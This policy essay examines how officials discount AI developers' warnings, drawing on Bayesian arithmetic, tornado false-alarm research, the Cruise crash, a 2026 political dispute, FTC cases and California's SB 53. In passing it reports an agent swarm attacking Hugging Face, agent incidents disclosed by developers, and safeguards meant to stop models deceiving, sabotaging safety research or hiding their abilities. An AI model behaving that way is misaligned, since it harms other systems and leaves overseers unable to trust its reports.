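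Officials might discount warnings about AI after an exaggerated claim about a model's abilities, as with Llama 4's leaderboard score, or after a false alarm about danger, as with GPT-2. A false alarm is more direct evidence of how reliable such warnings are.

### What a warning is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the size of the discount. Let p be an official's estimate, before any warning, of the chance that a new model is dangerous in some particular way. Let d be the share of dangerous models that the developer warns about, and f the share of harmless ones. After a warning, the estimate should be

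P(dangerous | warning) = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

For example, an official might think a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and know that its developer warns about 90% of dangerous models. If the developer also warns about 10% of harmless models, a warning raises the official's estimate to 32%. The same warning, even in identical words, raises it to only 7% if the developer warns about 60% of harmless models.

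Even the more careful developer's warnings would be wrong 68% of the time, because harmless models are so much more common than dangerous ones. Those warnings could still be worth heeding. If a precaution costs a fifth as much as the harm it would prevent, it makes sense whenever the chance of harm is above 20%. An official with that threshold would act on the careful developer's warning and ignore the other's. The official would stop acting on a developer's warnings once f passed about 19%.

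An independent test can change it back. Suppose an outside institute's test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. A positive result multiplies the odds of danger by nine, which raises the official's estimate from 7% to about 42%. If the developer had said nothing, the same result would have raised the estimate from 5% to 32%, so the official doesn't have to decide how far to trust the company.

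The 42% figure holds only if the test is independent and the official trusts the institute. If the institute reuses the developer's questions or relies on its records, the two may make the same mistake, and the true figure is lower. An official who thinks the institute flags 45% of harmless models, perhaps because it depends on developers for access, would raise their estimate only from 7% to 14% and still do nothing. Distrust of a developer therefore does the most harm when officials also come to distrust the institute that tests its models.

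### How a record changes the estimate

Officials have to infer f, the share of harmless models a developer warns about, from what the developer does. An official might be 90% sure that a developer is careful and warns about 10% of harmless models, but allow a 10% chance that it is careless and warns about 60%. A warning would then raise the official's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous to 24%, which is enough to act.

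Now suppose the developer issues one false alarm. Careless developers do this six times as often, so the official's suspicion that this developer is careless rises from 10% to 40%. The next warning then raises the estimate to only 14%, which changes the decision. But the damage isn't permanent. After two harmless releases without a warning, the next warning would raise the estimate to 23%.

An inflated test score matters less in this model. If careless warners inflate scores twice as often as careful ones, one inflated score raises the official's suspicion from 10% to 18%, and the next warning takes the estimate to just under 20%. If inflating scores is unrelated to careless warning, the score should make no difference. Companies that inflate scores could even be less likely to warn carelessly. A company that cares mainly about sales might exaggerate what its model can do and keep quiet about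 the dangers, so a warning from it would be unusually believable.

All this assumes that the developer behaves the same way whatever is at stake. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied speakers who know that their listeners can't see their motives and can judge them only by their actions. Even a speaker with hostile motives gains from being reliable, because each accurate report makes the next more credible. But sometimes a speaker gains more by using that reputation to mislead. Officials should therefore be careful about relying on a company's good record in small matters when the stakes suddenly rise, for instance before it goes public.

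Reputation is only one reason to believe an interested party. Little, in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, describes four others: the message may be easier to send if it is true, the speaker and listener may want the same thing, the listener may be able to verify the information, and the speaker may have committed in advance to a rule about what to report. A developer with a poor reputation can still be believed for these reasons. For example, Anthropic gave up sales by holding back Mythos Preview, and the owners of the affected software could check whether its exploits worked.

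### What false alarms do to people

Researchers have studied false alarms most thoroughly in weather forecasting. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and forecasters have long feared that people will start ignoring the warnings.

Simmons and Sutter (2009) provide the strongest evidence for that fear in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. After controlling for other factors, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. They also concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes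 to avoid false alarms, because the two effects were about equal.

Those effects are large, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Forecasters may issue more false alarms in places where tornadoes are hard to see coming, and that same difficulty could make tornadoes deadlier there in ways the controls missed.

An experiment avoids that problem. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide whether to salt a town's roads over a series of winter nights. An earlier account, LeClerc's (2014) *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the details. The 354 participants were psychology students. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was above 20%, the threshold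 in the example above. Most of the students received advice from a computer, and the researchers varied how readily it recommended salt.

| Computer recommended salt when the chance of frost was at least | Recommendations that were false alarms | Freezing nights it caught (of 18) | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 18 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 16 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
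| 30% | 60% | 12 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 7 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that students acted in line with the advice no more often than a group without advice would have by chance. Students who received the most false alarms showed a cry-wolf effect. They trusted the advice least, followed it less than the two middle groups did, and made the worst decisions. But a small reduction in false alarms, from 64% to 60%, made no significant difference on any measure.

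The advice in the last row missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Students followed it less, yet they rated it as trustworthy as any other. When people rate how much they trust a source, they seem to notice false alarms more readily than missed dangers. This should worry anyone who relies on AI developers to report danger, because a developer that rarely warns about anything might earn trust it doesn't deserve.

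Giving students the probability of frost along with the advice worked better than slightly reducing false alarms. At the 64% level, it raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and led to better decisions. A developer or institute could likewise publish a probability with each warning, which would also make it easier to check later whether its warnings had been reasonable.

Researchers disagree about how to read this experiment. A press release carried by InsuranceNewsNet, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, quotes LeClerc and Joslyn calling false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites the same experiment among studies that found no effect. Both readings have some basis, since only the highest false-alarm rate clearly did harm.

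Lim and colleagues ran four online surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States in 2016 and matched the answers to official records for each person's county. On average, about 87% of tornado warnings in those counties had been false alarms, but participants estimated 39%. Their estimates did not correlate with the records. A county's actual false alarm rate also did not predict whether people said they had taken shelter or otherwise protected themselves after a warning.

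People who believed that false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report taking action, the opposite of what the fable of the boy who cried wolf would suggest. Asked how they would respond after a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, though 44% also said they would be more critical of it. When a warning proved false, relief increased more than any other emotion.

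These are people's own accounts of what they did or would do, which may be flattering. The counties also differed less than the researchers wanted, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every recorded warning had been false. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier national survey of 804 people, by Trainor and colleagues, found the reverse, that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. Overall, the research suggests that false alarms can reduce trust and compliance, but not reliably, and that people will tolerate a great many of them.

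Officials who deal with AI are hard to compare with these people. A family in Alabama learns within an hour whether a tornado came, but an official may never learn whether a warning about an AI model was false, because the precautions may have worked or the danger may just be slow to arrive. Officials also have a reason for suspicion even before the first false alarm, because they hear from companies with obvious interests, while the weather service has nothing to sell.

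On the other hand, an official has advisers and can order a test, which a family with ten minutes to reach the basement can't. The official also has to justify the decision to other people, and a company's past embarrassments are a convenient excuse for doing nothing. The weather studies can't show which of these differences matters most. I wouldn't rely much on their exact numbers to predict how a ministry behaves, but they give good reason to doubt that one or two false alarms will make everyone stop listening.

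### Cruise: distrust that led to stricter action

Lost trust can also make officials harsher. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day and played a video of the crash. The department later said the footage it saw had ended at the first stop, and that it had learned about the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test cars with nobody at the wheel. It said that the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

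Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show it, but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented officials from seeing the dragging clearly. Nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging to them. The firm found no proof that the staff had meant to deceive the regulator, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Investors also sued General Motors over what it had told them about Cruise.

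The department had been milder in August 2023, when one of Cruise's taxis collided with a fire engine and it asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation. Part of the difference in October came from the dragging itself, which was alarming news about how the cars behaved. But the department named the misrepresentation as a separate ground, and a regulator that can't rely on a company's account of one crash has less reason to rely on its accounts of others.

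This fits the arithmetic, because Cruise was offering reassurance, and an official who discounts reassurance will be more worried. Suppose a company gives the all-clear to 90% of harmless systems and 10% of dangerous ones. Its all-clear lowers an official's estimate of the chance of danger from 5% to about 0.6%. If the official decides that the company would give the all-clear to 90% of dangerous systems too, the estimate stays at 5%. A reputation for exaggeration therefore doesn't always make officials do less. The effect depends largely on whether they think the company has exaggerated or hidden the danger.

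### The dispute of autumn 2026

By September 2026 the companies were warning of danger themselves. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and, in a widely read post, accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Amodei cited a July cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

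Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed in public. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated that they agreed. President Trump disagreed, and on 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI. That day he also phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference, and told the audience that robots would not take over the world.

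Sacks wrote that Amodei's proposal looked like regulatory capture, the same accusation LeCun had made over the espionage report. He told the companies to slow down by themselves if their unreleased models were so frightening, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also said they faced enormous liability if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. That point partly undermines any suggestion that the warnings are insincere, since a company has little to fear from such lawsuits unless it thinks such an attack is possible.

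Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop". Hallas (2026) adds in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks thought Coxon's resignation might have been "orchestrated". Carney (2026) made a similar charge in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that big business had no need to capture the rules because it had created them.

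Others thought the companies were advertising. Serazio (2026) pointed out in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering enormous share sales. He reasoned that a technology capable of ending civilisation could presumably also handle ordinary tasks such as a customer's email. He also recalled a March 2023 open letter in which Musk and others asked for a pause in AI development because of "profound risks to society and humanity". In his view, the warnings could be sincere and still work as a sales pitch, whether or not anyone intended that.

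Critics also complained that talk of extinction distracts people from present harm. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that the military already uses AI systems to kill people. At a briefing described in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), the Spanish AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras saw the warnings as marketing, distraction and an attempt to avoid responsibility. His colleague Senén Barro discounted one danger but not another, as a careful listener should. He saw no basis for claiming that an existential risk was imminent, but thought that people clearly needed to worry about cybersecurity.

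Many of the people dismissing the warnings had interests of their own. Huang sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. Uljan Sharka runs a company that competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. He told VandeHei (2026), in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, that the fears were "a big lie". Martindale (2026) noted in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that supporters of openly downloadable models were far less keen on outside control than the leading Western developers were.

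### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, called the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false". He argues first that experts outside the companies are just as worried. A 2024 survey covered 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. Alexander also names people who gave up money to raise the alarm, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise it.

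Some of Alexander's evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. He says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google until he resigned to speak out. Worried researchers may also have been more likely to answer the survey. Still, if companies had invented the fear to sell their products, it would be hard to explain why so many academics share it.

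Alexander's second argument is that Amodei's concerns predate Anthropic. Amodei took part in a long written debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology. In a 2017 interview, while employed at OpenAI, he worried about an arms race between developers and hoped to make them cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. This is good evidence that Amodei didn't think of the danger, or of coordinated restraint, as a way to help Anthropic sell shares.

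He also argues that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Trump made a similar point when he asked whether the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them, which he took as a sign of poor business sense. By Little's reasoning, doing so should make the warning more believable, because asking for costly rules is easier for someone who believes in the danger. This doesn't apply if a rule costs rivals even more, so the charge of regulatory capture depends on the details of each proposal and can't be settled by whether Amodei is sincere.

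A sincere warning can also be wrong. Alexander describes the younger Amodei as "anxious to the point of paranoia" and always insisting that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release. A person like that might sincerely call 60% of harmless models dangerous. Alexander's evidence is useful against the claim that the companies are lying, but it does little to persuade an official who thinks they are too easily frightened. The attack on Hugging Face is more useful evidence for that official because it happened, regardless of anyone's motives.

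### Disbelief or a different threshold

The Trump administration had other reasons for resisting regulation, most of them unrelated to whether the companies exaggerate. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025, before Llama 4, the Erdős announcement or Anthropic's espionage report. Garekar describes a preference for light regulation and a belief that the United States must stay ahead of China. Basu adds the stock market, the data centre building boom and Trump's sense that the AI boom belongs to him.

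In the arithmetic, a credibility discount lowers the official's estimate of danger. These other reasons mostly raise the threshold for acting on it. An official who thinks a slowdown would hand the lead to China might want a 50% chance of disaster before supporting one. The independent test that lifted the estimate to 42% would then not change the official's decision. Better evidence of danger can correct a credibility discount, but it doesn't address an official's objection to the consequences of acting.

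The public record better supports the threshold explanation, at least for the White House. Trump grouped fears about AI with climate change and the investigation into Russian interference, neither of which comes from companies selling AI. His charge of a hoax also covered companies with very different records. If he were reacting to past exaggeration, he should have doubted some of them more than others.

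Sacks comes closest to saying that he discounts warnings because of past exaggerations, but in September he mostly talked about what the companies stood to gain. An official could raise the same suspicion about a company that had never exaggerated anything. His April remark about crying wolf is better evidence that the companies' record mattered to him, but even then he accepted that the threat was real. The administration also acted on some warnings. It called in the banks over Mythos Preview and later cut off foreign access to its successors.

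Outside evidence also changed little. By September the British institute had published its tests of Mythos Preview, and the attack on Hugging Face was public. If the White House had resisted regulation mainly because it doubted the companies' word, this evidence should have moved it some way towards regulating. But the tests concerned hacking, while Trump was mainly dismissing takeover and extinction, and nobody has a comparable test for those. He may also have disbelieved the warnings because he disliked the remedy, in which case his belief can't be neatly separated from his threshold.

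It is harder to tell whether Congress discounts warnings about AI. In September its members were divided over regulation and had no firm plans, although voters were growing uneasy about AI before the midterm elections. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with the industry's leaders and saw them as a political liability. That could make politicians less willing to listen to a warning, but it doesn't show that they would disbelieve it. Even so, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on one day at the start of December, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Because the companies have similar interests, their warnings are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be, so an official who distrusts one company has little reason to be persuaded by the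 other two.

An experiment could separate the explanations much better than public statements can. Researchers could show legislative staff the same test result, telling half that it came from the developer and half that it came from a government institute. They would then ask each person how likely the danger was and what the government should do. If staff who were told it came from the developer thought the danger less likely and supported less action, they would be discounting the result because of its source. If both groups believed the result equally but still opposed action, they would have other reasons for opposing it.

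To test whether past exaggeration causes the discount, the researchers would also need to remind some of the staff of a specific overclaim or false alarm before showing them the result. With 200 people in each of two groups, and about half of them in favour of action, the standard error of the difference would be 5 percentage points, so the study could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, perhaps at least 14 points. Parliaments and ministries have enough staff for a study of that size, though persuading them to take part might be the hardest step.

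## Laws against misleading claims about AI

Officials and customers who can't check a company's claim have more reason to believe it if the company would be penalized for making a false one. In the United States, the penalty depends mostly on whether the company misled its customers, its investors or the public, because different laws protect each group.

### The test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against most businesses that deceive their customers. Under its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was misled.

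The agency judges the overall impression, so an accurate explanation further down may not make up for a false headline. That would have counted against Google, which explained the still pictures and typed prompts behind its Gemini film only in a linked blog post. Meta would have had a better defence over Llama 4, because it put the words "experimental chat version" in the same sentence as the score and was addressing programmers, whom the agency would expect to know more than the general public. But a company is liable if reasonable readers could take its statement in two ways and one of them is false.

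The FTC generally ignores puffery, which is exaggeration so obvious that ordinary consumers don't take it seriously. But in 1978 the agency rejected a puffery defence for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle", because the phrase made the seller's other exaggerated claims more believable.

### Weapons scanners and a text detector

Evolv Technologies sold AI-powered scanners to more than 800 schools in 40 states. In 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. After school officials made the system more sensitive, its false alarm rate rose to 50%.

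Evolv promised schools that its scanner would detect weapons, ignore harmless items such as laptops, and save money on staff. It could have kept the first promise alone by flagging everyone, or the second alone by flagging no one, but schools were paying for a scanner that did both. Stopping hundreds of students would also use up the promised savings on staff.

The proposed settlement banned Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy or the results of any tests. It also let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. These contracts generally ran for several years. Since Evolv settled, no court had to decide whether the allegations were true.

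Workado, a much smaller company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company advertised 98.3% accuracy and charged $49 a month for unlimited use. Students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis, trained it on research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT, and published it with their test results.

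Workado took its 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic text, but its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students had also tested the model on non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. Salaudeen and colleagues warn about this kind of mismatch between what a company tests and what it claims.

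The FTC itself then oversimplified the evidence. When it announced the case in April 2025, it gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general text, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% was the share of AI-written text that the model caught. If that figure and the 74.5% come from the same test, with equal amounts of human and AI writing, the model correctly identified 95.8% of the human writing (2 × 74.5 − 53.2), compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. The difference matters to students who fear being falsely accused of cheating, although Workado's own claim was still far too high.

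In August 2025 the FTC approved a final order that bans Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The company must also keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) sets out the most useful requirement, under which Workado would have to describe the evidence for a claim on the product's web page within a day of making it. Under a similar rule, Meta would have had to explain on Maverick's page that the score of 1417 came from a different model.

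The FTC's announcements list no fine in either case. Breaking a final order can cost a company up to $53,088 per violation, so the main financial threat is to a company that repeats the conduct the order prohibits.

### The agency's approach in 2026

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the FTC to review its past orders and change or drop any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC's *Rytr Order* explains that this review led the agency to set aside its settlement with Rytr, the maker of an AI writing assistant. However, Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* quotes the agency's December 2025 promise to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do. The agency said Rytr had not done so.

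In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total. The firms had allegedly deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening".

In a policy statement open for comment until 31 July 2026, the FTC also proposed that AI companies may be violating the law on deception if they distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. It suggested that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with this policy, and gave Colorado's AI law as an example. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, objected that obeying a state law is not deceptive and that the agency has no authority to override one. Under the agency's 1983 test for deception, a company could probably avoid the charge by clearly telling users what it had changed.

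None of these actions concerned a leading developer's test scores. States can also bring their own cases, and on 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) summarises the allegations as deceptive practices in the launch of ChatGPT and disregard of safety warnings.

### California's SB 53

Consumer law is poorly suited to claims about catastrophic danger, because many of the people at risk may never have used the product. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers such claims directly and has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not make "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risks their most powerful models pose, or about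 how they manage those risks.

Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must follow it and may not mislead anyone about whether they do.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escape its developer's or user's control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The ban clearly doesn't cover an inflated mathematics score, and it might not cover a false claim about how well a model helps human hackers. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, for example, people approved the main steps, which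 might count as meaningful oversight.

Within those limits, the ban applies to exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurance. A company could break the law by knowingly overstating a catastrophic risk to attract publicity, or by hiding one.

The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was also reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim is not protected. If this law had been in force when OpenAI announced GPT-2, the exception would probably have covered its tentative warning, since OpenAI admitted it wasn't sure it was making the right decision.

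Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the violation's severity and can't exceed $1 million. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that breaks the ban faces no fine under it.

The bill was stricter before its opponents objected. An earlier version set a maximum penalty of $10 million, had no good-faith exception, and required independent audits from 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

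New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has similar requirements for frameworks and reports. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, describe the Act's ban on false or misleading statements as covering what developers send to the regulator, including reports of serious safety incidents and confidential summaries of risk assessments, which are normally sent every three months. California's ban isn't limited to particular documents, so it also covers blog posts and interviews.

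New York developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A report written in three days is more likely to contain honest mistakes, so New York's regulator will have to be careful about what it treats as misleading.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came a few weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI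 of releasing the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it needed them only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI's tests had not found long-range autonomy, and its internal experts agreed.

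The company also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

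SB 53 treats breaking a framework and making misleading statements about it as separate violations, and the good-faith exception covers only the statements. If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI could not excuse their absence by showing that it had honestly misread the framework, though the exception might still protect its statements about complying. Nolan wrote that the fines could reach millions of dollars, but each violation is capped at $1 million, so the attorney general would have to prove several.

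OpenAI had given the model a high danger rating, and the dispute was about whether it then took the precautions it had promised. Nobody accused it of inflating a score. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 mostly just requires a company to choose a safety plan, follow it and be honest about it. Since the company writes the plan, it can make violations harder to prove by writing a vaguer one.

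### "Fully driverless" and "Level 4"

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was hard to settle partly because there was no agreed measure of long-range autonomy. An agreed definition made a large difference in a lawsuit that investors brought against General Motors, Cruise and several executives in December 2023, after a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian.

Investors can sue a company over false statements that were important to their decisions, but they must also show scienter, meaning the company knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true. Their case is therefore harder to prove than the FTC's, which doesn't depend on the company's state of mind.

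Cruise executives had repeatedly described the company's cars as "fully driverless" and as having "Level 4 autonomy". In March 2025, as Pao and colleagues explain, a federal court in Michigan rejected Cruise's argument that the two terms meant the same thing. It ruled that the investors could not sue over "fully driverless", because a reasonable investor would take the phrase to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car.

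"Level 4" comes from a scale published by SAE, an engineering standards body. A Level 4 car does all the driving under the conditions it is designed for, without needing a person to take over. The court let this part of the suit continue because it could compare Cruise's statements with that definition. The ruling came before trial and did not decide whether the cars met the standard.

A developer's reported score on a named benchmark is much like Cruise's "Level 4" claim, because an outsider can repeat the test under the same rules. A claim that a model reasons well is more like "fully driverless". Vague terms don't always protect a company, since Tesla lost its case in California over product names that no technical standard defined. But that case was about misleading car buyers, and the investors' suit shows that a defined term gives a court a firmer standard for testing a claim.

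Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, advise companies to use plain, non-technical language in public because critics are less likely to measure it against a definition. The advice is sensible for a client, but customers and officials would learn less if developers followed it. A regulator or large customer can counter this by insisting on defined terms.

The court also compared Cruise's public account of the crash with the official record. Cruise had publicly suggested that the taxi stopped on impact, while federal and state rules required it to report what had actually happened. The court found that the two accounts differed enough for the investors to claim that Cruise's statements were false and that it had acted with scienter.

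SB 53 will produce many more records that investors can use in this way. Investors can't collect the law's fines, but they can compare a developer's published framework and risk summaries with what its executives tell shareholders. Incident reports will be harder to get because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law.

Few such lawsuits exist so far. Pao and colleagues cite Cornerstone Research, which counted 16 AI-related class actions by investors in 2025. That was 7% more than in 2024 and 129% more than in 2023, which implies about 15 cases in 2024 and 7 in 2023.

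### Whether liability discourages warnings

SB 53 could make developers less open about catastrophic risk, because the simplest way to avoid making a misleading statement about it is to say nothing. Large developers still have to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model. But nothing requires a chief executive to discuss those risks in an interview or a researcher to write a blog post about them, and a cautious lawyer might advise against both.

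The good-faith exception answers much of this objection. Suppose a developer tests a model carefully and reports that it can't help anyone make a biological weapon, and an outside laboratory later shows that it can. The developer has not broken the ban, because its report was honest and reasonable. The exception would not protect a developer that had left out a contrary result from its own staff. It does protect a reasonable warning that turns out to be too pessimistic.

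A company might still stay quiet to avoid defending its statements in court, where it would have to disclose its records and a judge would decide afterwards what had been reasonable. The fine itself is a weak reason for silence. If a lawyer thinks a statement has a 1% chance of leading to the maximum penalty, the expected cost is $10,000.

Investor lawsuits can be much more expensive, and California's exception does not apply to them. Investors can also sue over statements that leave out a known danger, so playing down a risk isn't safe either.

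The ban does not seem to have stopped AI companies from speaking publicly so far. It was in force in September 2026 when Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and Altman and Demis Hassabis agreed. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI disclosed an incident involving its own AI agents, though SB 53 did not require it to. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days.

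These examples don't settle the question, because general warnings carry little legal risk. It is hard to prove that a forecast of disaster is false, and the companies could hardly have kept every incident secret. Specific statements are riskier, such as a claim that a model failed a weapons test or that a safeguard blocked 99% of attacks. If liability makes developers more guarded, they will probably cut these details first, even though officials need them most. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring developers to publish specific results.

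## Disclosure rules and outside testing

Requiring developers to publish specific results would help officials only if the developers also explained what the results meant. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs websites that track AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the dangerous-capability evaluations that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published. He concluded that the reports mostly did not support the companies' claims that their models weren't too dangerous.

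### Gaps in the developers' own reports

The reports usually gave scores without saying what score would have counted as dangerous. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It didn't explain why those scores put o3 below the danger threshold. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for biological and hacking dangers but published no results, although it had advertised a leaderboard score for the same model family.

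Some tests also seemed to miss much of what the models could do. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while the evaluation group METR had already got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 when Anthropic tested it, so changing the tester made ten times as much difference as changing the model. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, and there may have been a good reason for the gap, but it didn't give one. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

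Stein-Perlman called these examples cherry-picked, because the companies had published too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show that a safety report can badly underestimate a model's capabilities, but not how often this happens. A developer promoting a product would have noticed a score of 0.21 that should have been 0.51, but in a safety report, the developer prefers the lower score.

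Outsiders now see more than the published reports. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR (2026) also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research, then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

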